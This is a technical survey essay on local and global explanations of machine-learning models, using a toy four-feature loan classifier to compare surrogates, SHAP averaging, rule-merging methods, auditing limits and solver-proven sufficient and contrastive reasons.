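# Local and global explanations of machine-learning models, and whether formal methods have closed the gap between them

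## What local and global explanations are, and what the surveys leave open

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. A learning algorithm, not a programmer, works out a model's decision rule from examples, and the main difficulty is that this rule can be far too long for anyone to follow. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, an image-recognition network that has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture.

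Researchers therefore build shorter accounts of what a model does, of two kinds. A local explanation accounts for one output on one input. It might explain why the model refused a particular loan applicant or flagged a particular scan. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a whole set of inputs. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, while the bank's auditor wants a global one because they have to decide whether the bank should use the model at all. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), a general survey, reports that local explanations are the most common kind for deep neural networks, and that global interpretability is difficult to achieve in practice even for models with few parameters.

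Formal explainable AI, a younger branch of the field, uses logic, automated solvers and mathematical proof. It began with exact explanations of single decisions and has since produced several kinds of global explanation with guarantees. Whether these close the gap between local and global explanations depends on what the gap is, and the surveys are surprisingly vague about that.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

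A classifier is a function that assigns a class to every input. An input is a list of feature values, and the feature space is the set of all possible inputs, including those that never appear in real data. With n yes/no features, the feature space has 2ⁿ members. Four features give 16 members, thirty give more than a billion, and two hundred give more than any computer could list.

A hypothetical lender records four yes/no facts about each applicant, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: has a permanent job (x1), has an income above some threshold (x2), has a guarantor (x3) and applied online (x4). The lender's classifier, f, returns 1 to approve and 0 to refuse. It returns x2 (income) for applicants with a permanent job and x3 (guarantor) for everyone else, so x4 has no effect. That is, f(x) = (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x3), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

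A competing lender uses a classifier, g, with the two branches swapped. It returns x3 when x1 = 1 and x2 when x1 = 0. Since x4 does not affect the output in either case, the truth table needs only eight rows, each covering two inputs.

| x1 (job) | x2 (income) | x3 (guarantor) | f | g | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
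| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The two classifiers disagree exactly when x2 and x3 differ, which happens on half of all inputs. Yet both depend on the same three features, and both approve eight of the sixteen possible applicants. A global explanation that fits f and g equally well therefore leaves out something that affects the decision for half of the applicants.

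### One decision, the whole model, and the surrogate

An applicant with a permanent job, a high income and no guarantor applies online, which gives the input (1, 1, 0, 1), and the classifier f approves the application. A good local explanation is that the job and the income guarantee approval, whatever the other two values are. Researchers in formal methods call such a set of features a sufficient reason. The popular method LIME gives a looser local explanation. It makes small changes to the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them to approximate the original model near that input.

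For f, the global explanation can be the rule itself. A real model has no rule that short, so analysts usually build a surrogate, a simpler model such as a small decision tree or a list of if-then rules that imitates the classifier, and read that instead. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the classifier agree. For example, the surrogate h(x) = x2, "approve exactly when income is high", agrees with f on all eight inputs where x1 = 1 and on four of the eight where x1 = 0, so its fidelity is 12/16, or 75%. Its fidelity to g is also 75%, because it agrees with g on all eight inputs where x1 = 0 and on four of the eight where x1 = 1. By the standard measure, then, h describes f and g equally well, even though they disagree on half of the inputs. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. If the analyst's records contain only people with permanent jobs (x1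 = 1), h scores 100% against f.

The vocabulary for these tasks comes largely from *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018). A black box is a model whose internal logic is hidden from its users. The survey distinguishes four problems: explaining a model (giving its whole logic), explaining an outcome (giving the reasons for one decision), inspecting a model (giving some representation of how it works), and designing a transparent model from the start, which avoids the need for an explanation afterwards.

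Inspection falls somewhere between the other two. A typical tool is the partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output when one feature takes a given value in every record. With averages taken over the feature space, the income plots for f and g both rise from 0.25 to 0.75. The job plots are both flat at 0.5, as if having a job made no difference, although switching x1 reverses the decision on half of all inputs. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, a survey for practitioners, Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) warn that influences in opposite directions can cancel in the average in this way. The plot is accurate about the whole model, but it shows much less than most readers would assume.

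### What "global" means depends on the survey

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) has the strictest definition among the surveys. It says a global method returns a "complete explanation valid for any instance". The survey, which Guidotti co-wrote, extends his earlier one. On a strict reading of the definition, the surrogate h is not a global explanation of f, since it is wrong on four inputs. Yet the survey describes measuring a surrogate's fidelity by comparing it with the black box on the instances that trained the surrogate. That measurement covers only a sample, so it would not reveal the gap when the analyst's records contain only people with permanent jobs.

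The strict definition can also be satisfied trivially. Gilpin and colleagues observe that printing out all of a neural network's operations and parameters gives a perfectly complete explanation, which is valid for any instance but useless to a reader. They instead treat completeness as a matter of degree, so an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They also say a method should offer a range of trade-offs between completeness and readability. This view seems to describe existing methods more accurately, though it drops the requirement that an explanation be valid for any instance.

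*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviews more than 50 earlier surveys to unify their terms, and defines global explanations in two ways. The early definition is informal and describes them as covering the model and its logic as a whole. The later one is based on range of validity. An explanation is local if it is valid in a neighbourhood of one input or a group of inputs, and global if it is valid in the "complete (valid) input space". A surrogate counts as valid wherever high fidelity can be expected. This definition is nearly mathematical, but it sets no threshold for "high", and the bracketed "valid" leaves open whether the space includes impossible combinations of features.

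Schwalbe and Finzel note that rule extraction, the family of methods that derive if-then rules from a trained model, usually provides only global approximations. Their example is Validity Interval Analysis, a 1995 method that works with pairs of input and output intervals, yet they mark it as global in their summary table. So a method can be labelled global without being exactly valid across the complete input space. Gilpin and colleagues had already cautioned that extracted rules may not be truly faithful to the network. They describe the decision trees that DeepRED builds from a deep network, layer by layer, as closely faithful but sometimes quite large, and slow and memory-intensive to build. Schwalbe and Finzel add that DeepRED's rules are a decent length only for small networks.

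Carrillo and colleagues write that global methods aim to describe the model as a whole, but because this is so difficult for complex models, the methods commonly "lower the bar" and explain the model only up to a modular level, part by part. They don't address whether understanding the parts amounts to understanding the whole.

With definitions this loose, the surveys disagree about individual methods. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. Bodria and colleagues list it in their tables as both global and local, Schwalbe and Finzel classify it as a typical local-only method, and Carrillo and colleagues list it as local. Anchors, a method that looks for an if-then rule behind a prediction, is both local and global for Bodria and colleagues but only local for Carrillo and colleagues. Part of the disagreement probably arises because people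 often merge many local explanations into a global one, so either label can fit the same method.

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, still find no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. Papers from 2026 draw the basic distinction much as before, but they differ on which inputs "global" covers. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which is about models that analyse tissue images, a local explanation covers one slide or one region of a slide, and a global one characterises the model across a cohort or population. Global explanations cover the entire dataset in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) and the entire input space in *Regional Explanations* (2026).

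A feature's global importance can differ depending on whether it is measured over a dataset, the population or the feature space. Over a dataset of people with permanent jobs, the guarantor has no influence on f. Over the population, its influence equals the share of applicants without such jobs, and over the feature space it decides half of all cases. A reader told only that "globally, x3 is unimportant" cannot tell which of the three the author meant.

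### Three demands on a global explanation

These open questions show fairly clearly what is missing: a definition of what the global explanation claims, an account of how it relates to local explanations, and a proof that the claim holds for a stated set of inputs.

Definition is the easiest of the three, and some recent papers provide one. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), a global explanation of f is a model of low complexity that approximates f well on a stated region of the input space, for instance the inputs on which people intend to use f. A local explanation meets the same conditions on a ball of some radius r around one input x\*. This makes explicit both the region and the error that has to be small. Bassan, Amir and Katz, in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), complain that much of what the field knows about the two kinds remains informal. For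 the local version, they ask a precise question about a classifier and one input x. For the global version, they remove x from the question and require the condition to hold for every x in the feature space. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) make much the same distinction, with a global explanation referring to no specific instance and covering the whole domain.

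Inferring a global explanation from local ones, or a local explanation from a global one, works only under further conditions. Carrillo and colleagues treat both steps as nearly obvious. They write that one can approach a global understanding by aggregating local knowledge, and that the converse is "straightforward" because whoever can interpret a model globally can explain a single prediction. But a global explanation can be wrong about a single case. The surrogate h, a global account of f with 75% fidelity, approves an applicant with a high income but no job and no guarantor because of the income, while f refuses the same applicant. In the other direction, an analyst could collect a correct local explanation for each of the eight possible applicants with permanent jobs, find that job and income suffice every time, and never learn that guarantors matter.

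The definitions by region have the same problem. Let distance be the number of features on which two inputs differ, and let r = 1, so that each ball contains an input and its four neighbours. Around (1, 1, 1, 0), the surrogate h agrees with f on all five inputs. Around (0, 1, 0, 0), it agrees on only three of five. Average agreement over a large region doesn't guarantee a useful minimum level of agreement in a small one, unless the average is perfect or someone proves a bound for every ball. Bassan and colleagues mention a simpler warning from the textbook literature that even a linear classifier's weights, which can help to interpret its individual decisions, may not explain its behaviour globally.

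Most methods do not meet the requirement for proof. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) argues that most XAI work has no formal guarantee of correctness, which makes it hard to determine how far to trust the model. Testing on a sample cannot replace a proof because it covers too little of the feature space. With thirty yes/no features, a million distinct test inputs cover less than 0.1% of that space. However, a proof need not cover every conceivable input. A theorem can apply only to applicants with permanent jobs, for example, as long as it states that restriction.

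The demands are also independent of one another, so it helps to check each one separately. For example, "The classifier approves exactly half of the feature space" is a precise statement about f that anyone can prove from the truth table, but it is equally true of g and doesn't explain any individual loan decision.

### How a solver or a verifier proves a claim

A solver is a program that decides whether any input satisfies a logical condition. To prove a claim about a classifier, one writes the classifier as a formula, adds the opposite of the claim, and has the solver search for an input that makes the whole thing true. For the claim that f approves every applicant with a high income, the solver looks for an input with x2 = 1 and f(x) = 0. It will return one such as (0, 1, 0, 0), which refutes the claim. If the condition is strengthened to a permanent job and a high income, no input leads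 to a refusal. Once the solver has established this, the claim holds for every input that fits the condition, including those that no dataset contains. A good solver doesn't need to try inputs one by one, since a single contradiction can rule out a huge group of them. A verifier does the same for a neural network. It treats the network's weights and units as a system of arithmetic constraints and searches a stated region for an input that breaks the claim. In practice, the program also commonly runs out of time or memory before it finds a counterexample or a proof. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy also covers solvers, in a one-sentence entry on explanations whose form readily allows the use of such tools.

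### What the proof may cost

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, which here is the classifier plus the question about it. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Computing f's answer for one applicant is an example. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Does f refuse anyone with a high income?" is in NP because a refused applicant with a high income is such a certificate. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has a short certificate of this kind. "Does f approve everyone with a job and a high income?" is in coNP because a single counterexample proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows of a short certificate for "yes" that works for classifiers in general. A problem is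 hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that P differs from NP. If it does, no algorithm solves the complete problems of NP or coNP in polynomial time on every input. Known methods take exponential time in the worst case, where a few more features can multiply the work many times over.

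Many questions about explanations are harder still, because they stack one search on another. One example is whether, for a given classifier, applicant and number k, there are k or fewer features whose values alone force the applicant's result. This combines a search for a set of features with a check that every setting of the other features leaves the result unchanged. If k were fixed at two, a program could go through the pairs one by one, and the question would be no harder than coNP. But when k is part of the question, the number of candidate sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. Such problems are at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP and coNP. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020), which treats explanation questions as yes/no or counting problems, describes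 the class Σ₂ᵖ at that level as everything solvable in NP with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in a single step. Its counterpart, Π₂ᵖ, covers questions of the form "for every … there is some …". In practice, a program may have to call a solver many times, and each call is already hard.

The last class, #P (pronounced "sharp P"), consists of problems of counting the inputs that meet a condition, where a program can check each input quickly. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time program with instant answers to #P questions could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including those in the second level. Whether a surrogate agrees with its classifier on every input is a coNP question, since one disagreement refutes it. Computing the surrogate's exact fidelity over the feature space requires counting the inputs on which the two agree, which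 is a #P problem. In the worst case, computing exactly how often a surrogate agrees with its classifier is therefore harder than proving that it always does. All of these classes describe worst cases, and a solver may handle one network in seconds but fail on another of the same size.

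## Combining local explanations into a global one without proof

A natural way to explain a whole model is to explain many single decisions and combine the results. Researchers developed the main methods between 2016 and 2021, and work from 2025 and 2026 refines them and shows where some fail. Depending on the method, the output is a few example cases, a set of clusters, a short list of rules or one number per feature.

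### Selecting and sorting cases

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced both LIME and SP-LIME ("submodular pick"). SP-LIME takes a set of inputs, a LIME explanation for each, and the number of explanations a reader has time to look at. It arranges the explanations in a table with one row per input and one column per feature, where each entry is the size of that feature's weight. For text, a feature's overall importance is the square root of its column total. The algorithm then picks inputs one at a time, each time choosing the input whose explanation adds the most importance from features that no earlier pick has covered.

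Finding the best possible selection is NP-hard, but this step-by-step procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage. The guarantee is only about which features the reader gets to see, so it would hold even if every LIME explanation were wrong. The procedure can also reach full coverage too early. For the lender's classifier f, a LIME explanation near the applicant with a job, a high income and no guarantor gives large weights to job and income and a small one to the guarantor. This explanation covers every feature f uses, so a second applicant can't increase coverage, and the reader learns very little about how f treats people without jobs.

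Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the picks help someone choose between two models. They trained pairs of random forests (models in which many decision trees vote) whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on validation data but by at least 5 on test data. Over 800 runs, a simulated user found the better model more often with SP-LIME's picks than with random ones, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, reports that in a test with people, 75% chose the better classifier from randomly picked cases and a larger share did so with SP-LIME. It also notes that the method takes a lot of computation, since it needs a LIME explanation for every input in the set. These results are decent evidence that the picks are useful, though most people chose correctly even with random cases.

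*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Lapuschkin and colleagues, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts all the cases instead of selecting a few. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language, and researchers use the name for models that reach correct answers through irrelevant cues. SpRAy takes a heatmap for each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the output. It shrinks the heatmaps to a coarser grid, measures the similarity of every pair, and groups them by spectral clustering. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes the original output as a set of coordinates and a list of eigenvalues, from which the researchers judged the structure by hand. Someone then has to look at the images in each cluster and work out what strategy the model used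 for them.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses SpRAy because a heatmap for one image cannot show that a model consistently avoids spurious cues. The study used handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clear clusters, one where the model relied on colour and one where it relied on shape. But this shortcut was planted, and it affected half the class. A shortcut that affects only a handful of images might not form a visible cluster, and one that affects no image in the sample can't form one. Schwalbe and Finzel give SpRAy as their example of moving from local to global explanations, although its clusters don't meet their requirement that a global explanation be valid across the complete input space.

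### Merging local rules

Rules are more definite than clusters, because anyone can check whether a rule agrees with the model on a given input. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with one local if-then rule per record and merges the rules step by step into a short global list. The local rules come from LORE, which fits a decision tree around a single input and extracts a rule from the tree.

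At each step, GLocalX tries to merge the two most similar rule sets, where similarity is the number of records that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers. It uses two operations. If the rules agree about a record, "join" widens the ranges of the features they share and drops any feature that appears in only one of them. If they conflict, "cut" keeps the rule with the higher fidelity and narrows the other. GLocalX accepts the merged set only if it scores at least as well on the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. It works on batches of 128 records, repeats until no merge helps, and then discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

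Setzu and colleagues reject exact logical inference. One rule follows from another only if its region lies inside the other's, so exact inference would produce a "global" model just as local as the original rules. Approximate merging, however, can turn two correct rules into a false one. For f, "job and high income: approve" and "high income and guarantor: approve" both hold for every possible input, and they give the same result for an applicant who has all three. Merging them drops the job and the guarantor and leaves "high income: approve". This is the surrogate h again, which wrongly approves applicants who have only a high income. If the batch contains no such applicant, the merged rule is shorter and looks just as accurate, so it scores better on the criterion.

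The experiments compare GLocalX with the union of all the local rules and with a decision tree trained on the black box's outputs. Adult is a census dataset about income, COMPAS covers criminal defendants, German contains credit records, and Diva contains Italian tax records. The table gives fidelity on held-out records, with the number of rules in brackets.

| Dataset and black box | GLocalX | Union of local rules | Decision tree |
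|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 91.2% (5) | 88.0% (6,838) | 91.7% (1,068) |
| COMPAS, neural network | 75.9% (3) | 62.7% (1,515) | 78.9% (1,014) |
| COMPAS, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 65.8% (1,515) | 90.6% (452) |
| German, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 76.6% (210) | 83.0% (76) |
| Diva, random forest | 85.4% (26) | 79.4% (2,013) | 85.3% (976) |

The compression is impressive, and merging local rules clearly works better than just collecting them. The decision tree usually has somewhat higher fidelity but is far too long to read. The difference in fidelity is largest for a random forest trained on Adult, where the tree reaches 95.9% with 926 rules and GLocalX reaches 90.2% with 10. Setzu and colleagues also tried a version that uses the local rules and records generated from an estimate of the data distribution, but no real data. Its fidelity for the Adult neural network was 88.0%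 with 10 rules.

A short rule list can still be hard to interpret. One six-rule list for COMPAS labels men under 45 with four or more prior offences as non-recidivist, and labels anyone whose past time in prison is below 8 as recidivist. Many defendants could match both rules. GLocalX applies the most accurate matching rule, so a reader cannot interpret one rule without knowing how its accuracy ranks against the others. Records that match no rule get the majority class.

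A newer method, *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025), avoids some of this loosening. It takes from each local explanation only the set of features marked as important. It then finds the sets that recur often and would appear in fewer explanations if any feature were added. For each of these sets, CFIRE draws boxes around the sample inputs, keeping inputs with different predicted classes in separate boxes, and then selects a small number of boxes that together cover the sample. Local explainers often disagree about the same prediction, but CFIRE works with any that mark important features, so an analyst can try several and keep the best result. Müller and colleagues tested it on 700 models, 50 for each of 14 datasets, and found suitable rules for nearly all of them.

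CFIRE uses the smallest box that contains the examples, so it does not extend a rule beyond the observed range, but the box can still contain unobserved inputs. Suppose the sample contains two high-income applicants whom f approves, one with a job and no guarantor, the other with a guarantor and no job. The smallest box around them allows any value for job and guarantor, so it also includes the applicant with neither, whom f refuses. CFIRE would separate that applicant only if they were in the sample.

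### From fidelity scores to consistent rules

GLocalX's fidelity figures were properly measured on records that the merging procedure had not seen, but they are still averages over a sample. If the 2,930 records in the Adult test set are a random draw from the population, the true fidelity of the five-rule list is within about one percentage point of 91.2%, with 95% confidence. For German, with 89 test records, the margin is nearly nine points either way. These averages also don't show which groups the errors affect. A random sample of 2,930 people will miss a group that makes up one in 10,000 of the population about three times in four, and the rules could be wrong about every member of that group.

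One reply is to require rules that have no exceptions in the data. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which Cynthia Rudin and Yaron Shaposhnik co-wrote, gives an example from a credit dataset. The model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving debt burden above 73. Under the formal definition in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a rule is a globally consistent explanation of one applicant's prediction if the applicant satisfies the rule and the model makes the same prediction for every row of the dataset that satisfies it.

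Such a rule also links local and global explanations. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) observes that it can be seen as one clause of a global rule list, the one that applies to the applicant in question. The paper says that consistent rules can be difficult to find, and it relaxes the consistency requirement so that a rule can cover more people.

The guarantee is exact, but "global" here means across the rows of a dataset, so the 701st person who meets the conditions may get a different prediction. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) searches more actively for exceptions. A counterfactual is an altered version of an input that gets a different decision, so one that still satisfies a rule refutes that rule. The paper reports that Anchors and MinSetCover both returned some rules that were not globally consistent, while its own method, GreedyRuleCF,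 returned only consistent rules with no redundant conditions. This comes close to what a solver does, but it depends on the counterfactual program finding an exception whenever one exists.

### Averaging Shapley values

SHAP calculates a feature's share of the credit as follows. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep the input's values and the others vary at random. The Shapley value of feature i, out of d features, is

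φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In other words, the features are revealed one at a time, and φᵢ is the average change when feature i is revealed, over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for models built from decision trees, which made it practical to explain every record in a dataset. They score a feature globally by averaging the magnitude of its Shapley value over all records.

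Coding every feature and output of the two lenders' classifiers as +1 for yes and −1 for no gives f = ½(x2 + x3 + x1x2 − x1x3), and g is the same with the signs of the last two terms reversed. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the features are independent and the Shapley value splits each product equally between its two features. For f, the values are φ₁ = x1(x2 − x3)/4, φ₂ = x2(2 + x1)/4 and φ₃ = x3(2 − x1)/4. The applicant with a job, a high income and no guarantor gets 0.5 for the job, 0.75 for the income and −0.25 for the missing guarantor, which add up to f's output of 1.

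| Feature | Size of Shapley value under f | Size under g | Mean, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (job) | 0.5 if income and guarantor differ, otherwise 0 | the same | 0.25 |
| x2 (income) | 0.75 with a job, 0.25 without | 0.25 with a job, 0.75 without | 0.5 |
| x3 (guarantor) | 0.25 with a job, 0.75 without | 0.75 with a job, 0.25 without | 0.5 |
| x4 (online) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are identical, although the classifiers disagree on half of all inputs. Every local value here is exact, so the loss of information comes entirely from the averaging.

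Lundberg and colleagues warn that a feature with low global importance can be extremely important for specific individuals, and they recommend plotting one dot per person instead of a single bar showing the average. In their mortality data on 14,407 people, these plots show medical measurements that rarely matter but have a large effect when they do. The plots don't distinguish f from g, however, because under both, each feature's dots have the same positions and the same colours (which show the feature's own value). The analyst can distinguish them by plotting the effect of income and colouring the dots by job, because the large effects belong to people with jobs under f and to people without jobs under g. But the analyst has to choose the right pair of features, and the plot still covers only the records in the dataset.

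The average can even be zero for a feature that matters. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function on data that lie on a ring in the plane. The function depends on both coordinates, yet the first coordinate's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because interventional SHAP, the common version, combines feature values from different records and so evaluates the function away from the ring. The function's values there can be chosen to hide the dependence.

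Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled records come from what they call the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that individual features take. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on this set if and only if the model's output there does not depend on the feature. They also show that if a feature's average value over the shuffled data is small, removing the feature has little effect. The second result also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, regardless of how accurate it is. In the lender example the inputs already include every combination, so the zero for x4 does prove that neither classifier needs it. This guarantee is global, but it covers only which features can be dropped, so it does not distinguish f from g, which can both drop x4.

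Another reply is to compute the values exactly. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that local and global values of both interventional and baseline SHAP can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that predict a number. Baseline SHAP replaces missing features with the values of one fixed reference input. The results hold for data distributions described by hidden Markov models, a family that includes independent features and any finite dataset. For tree ensembles that classify, even computing the global baseline values is NP-hard, and Marzouk and colleagues prove similar hardness results for some neural networks.

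Their global value is the average of the signed local values, so positive and negative effects cancel. If the features are independent and the same distribution supplies both the inputs and the replacement values, the interventional version is zero for every feature of every model, because the average of v(S) is then the same for every S. All four features therefore get exactly zero under both f and g. The baseline version distinguishes f from g. With a reference applicant who has no job, a low income and no guarantor, income gets 0.25 and guarantor gets 0.75 under f, and these values are swapped under g. But with a reference applicant who has a job, a high income and a guarantor, the values under f become −0.75 for income and −0.25 for guarantor, so income now has the larger effect. Exact computation removes the sampling error, but the ranking still depends on the analyst's choice of reference.

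### Judging a model from its local explanations

All of these methods depend on the quality of the local explanations, which an outsider may have no good way to check. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who gets a random sample of inputs, with the model's decisions and explanations for them, but no access to the model. A company's job applicants could be in this position if they pooled the decisions and explanations they received.

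Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region around an input plus a simple classifier that should imitate the model there. LIME and Anchors fit this description, but Shapley values do not, because it is unclear what region they refer to. An explanation fails if its simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the region. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations fail. To test one, the auditor needs other sampled inputs in the same region, so the key quantity is λ, the share of the population in the smallest region.

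They prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With much less data, any auditing method will be wrong with probability at least one third for some model and set of explanations. They also give an auditing method that succeeds with data proportional to 1/λ. If all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, "job and high income: approve" applies to a quarter of them, and a few hundred records are plenty to test it. An explanation that fixes thirty such features would apply to about one person in a billion.

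Explanations in high dimensions may have to be confined to such tiny regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the model assigns one class to the middle sphere and another to the inner and outer ones. If a linear explanation covers a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either it is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, which is about one part in 69 trillion in thirty dimensions. They expect similar problems with explanations of image classifiers, while Anchors on tables with few features can remain auditable. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model locally, and a provider could still mislead people in other ways. They conclude that an auditor of complex models needs much fuller access, possibly including the model's parameters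 or its training data.

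## Proven explanations of single decisions

An auditor who has the model's parameters can have a solver prove an explanation or find an exception to it, rather than estimate from a sample whether it is right. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces this approach to two research teams that worked independently on an alternative to the popular methods, which can return an explanation that fits both a refused loan and an approved one. In 2018, one team looked for prime implicants, combinations of conditions that guarantee that a yes/no formula is true and contain no unnecessary conditions. In 2019, the other used logical abduction, the search for assumptions from which an observation follows. According to Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, the two approaches are equivalent, although abduction extends more easily to models with numerical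 outputs.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let v be the input to explain and F the feature space. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction f(v) if

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → f(x) = f(v).

In words, every input that has the same values as v on the features in S gets the same class, whatever its other values are. A set C is a contrastive reason if

∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in C) and f(x) ≠ f(v).

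Changing only features in C can therefore change the prediction. The set of all features trivially satisfies both definitions (unless the classifier never changes its answer), so researchers look for subset-minimal reasons, from which no feature can be dropped. For a model that predicts a number, Marques-Silva replaces "the same class" with "an output within a chosen distance δ of the original".

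An applicant who has a permanent job, a high income and a guarantor, and who did not apply online, is the input (1, 1, 1, 0). The lender's classifier f approves this applicant, and this decision has two minimal sufficient reasons, {x1, x2} (job and income) and {x2, x3} (income and guarantor). Job and guarantor together are not sufficient, because f refuses an applicant who has both but whose income is low. The minimal contrastive reasons are {x2}, because f would refuse the applicant without the high income, and {x1, x3}, because f would also refuse the applicant without both the job and the guarantor.

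Under the competing classifier g, the minimal sufficient reasons for the same applicant are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, and the minimal contrastive reasons are {x3} and {x1, x2}. The full lists of reasons therefore distinguish f from g, which the averaged Shapley values could not do. But {x2, x3} is sufficient under both, so an analyst who sees only that reason can't tell which classifier made the decision.

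### Finding a reason by deletion

The standard algorithm starts with all features fixed at the input's values. It removes one feature and asks the solver whether any input that keeps the remaining values gets a different class. If there is none, the feature stays out. If there is one, the algorithm restores the feature. Then it moves on to the next. For f at (1, 1, 1, 0), the steps are:

| Feature removed | Values still fixed | Input with a different class | Result |
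|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | none | leave out x1 |
| x2 | x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | restore x2 |
| x3 | x2 = 1, x4 = 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | restore x3 |
| x4 | x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | none | leave out x4 |

The result is {x2, x3}. Trying x3 first would have given {x1, x2}. A single pass is enough because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when more features are fixed. If the algorithm could not remove x2 while x3 and x4 were fixed, it can't remove x2 later, when fewer features are fixed. The algorithm therefore makes one solver call per feature. The result is subset-minimal, though a different order might give a smaller set.

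*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) describes a faster variant that uses binary search to test groups of features. The variant needs roughly k log m calls for m features, where k is the size of the largest minimal reason, so it helps most when reasons are short. The paper also describes programs that use LIME, SHAP or a sensitivity measure to decide which features to try removing first. These heuristics can affect which reason the program finds, but they can't make it wrong.

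The time each call takes depends on the model. For a linear classifier, the call is a linear program, which a solver can finish in polynomial time. Most neural networks in this research use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. The usual encoding gives each unit a yes/no variable for whether it is active, so with 24 units the solver may have to rule out up to 16.8 million on/off patterns.

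In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) measured sizes and times for 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. They explained predictions from XGBoost models, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and from neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Every run finished on a laptop within the time limits. The table gives means, with medians in brackets.

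| Model | Features in a sufficient reason | Time | Features in a contrastive reason | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | 9.0 (8) | 1.53 s (0.27 s) | 2.0 (1) | 0.78 s (0.18 s) |
| Neural networks | 19.7 (15) | 0.24 s (0.08 s) | 2.1 (1) | 0.06 s (0.03 s) |

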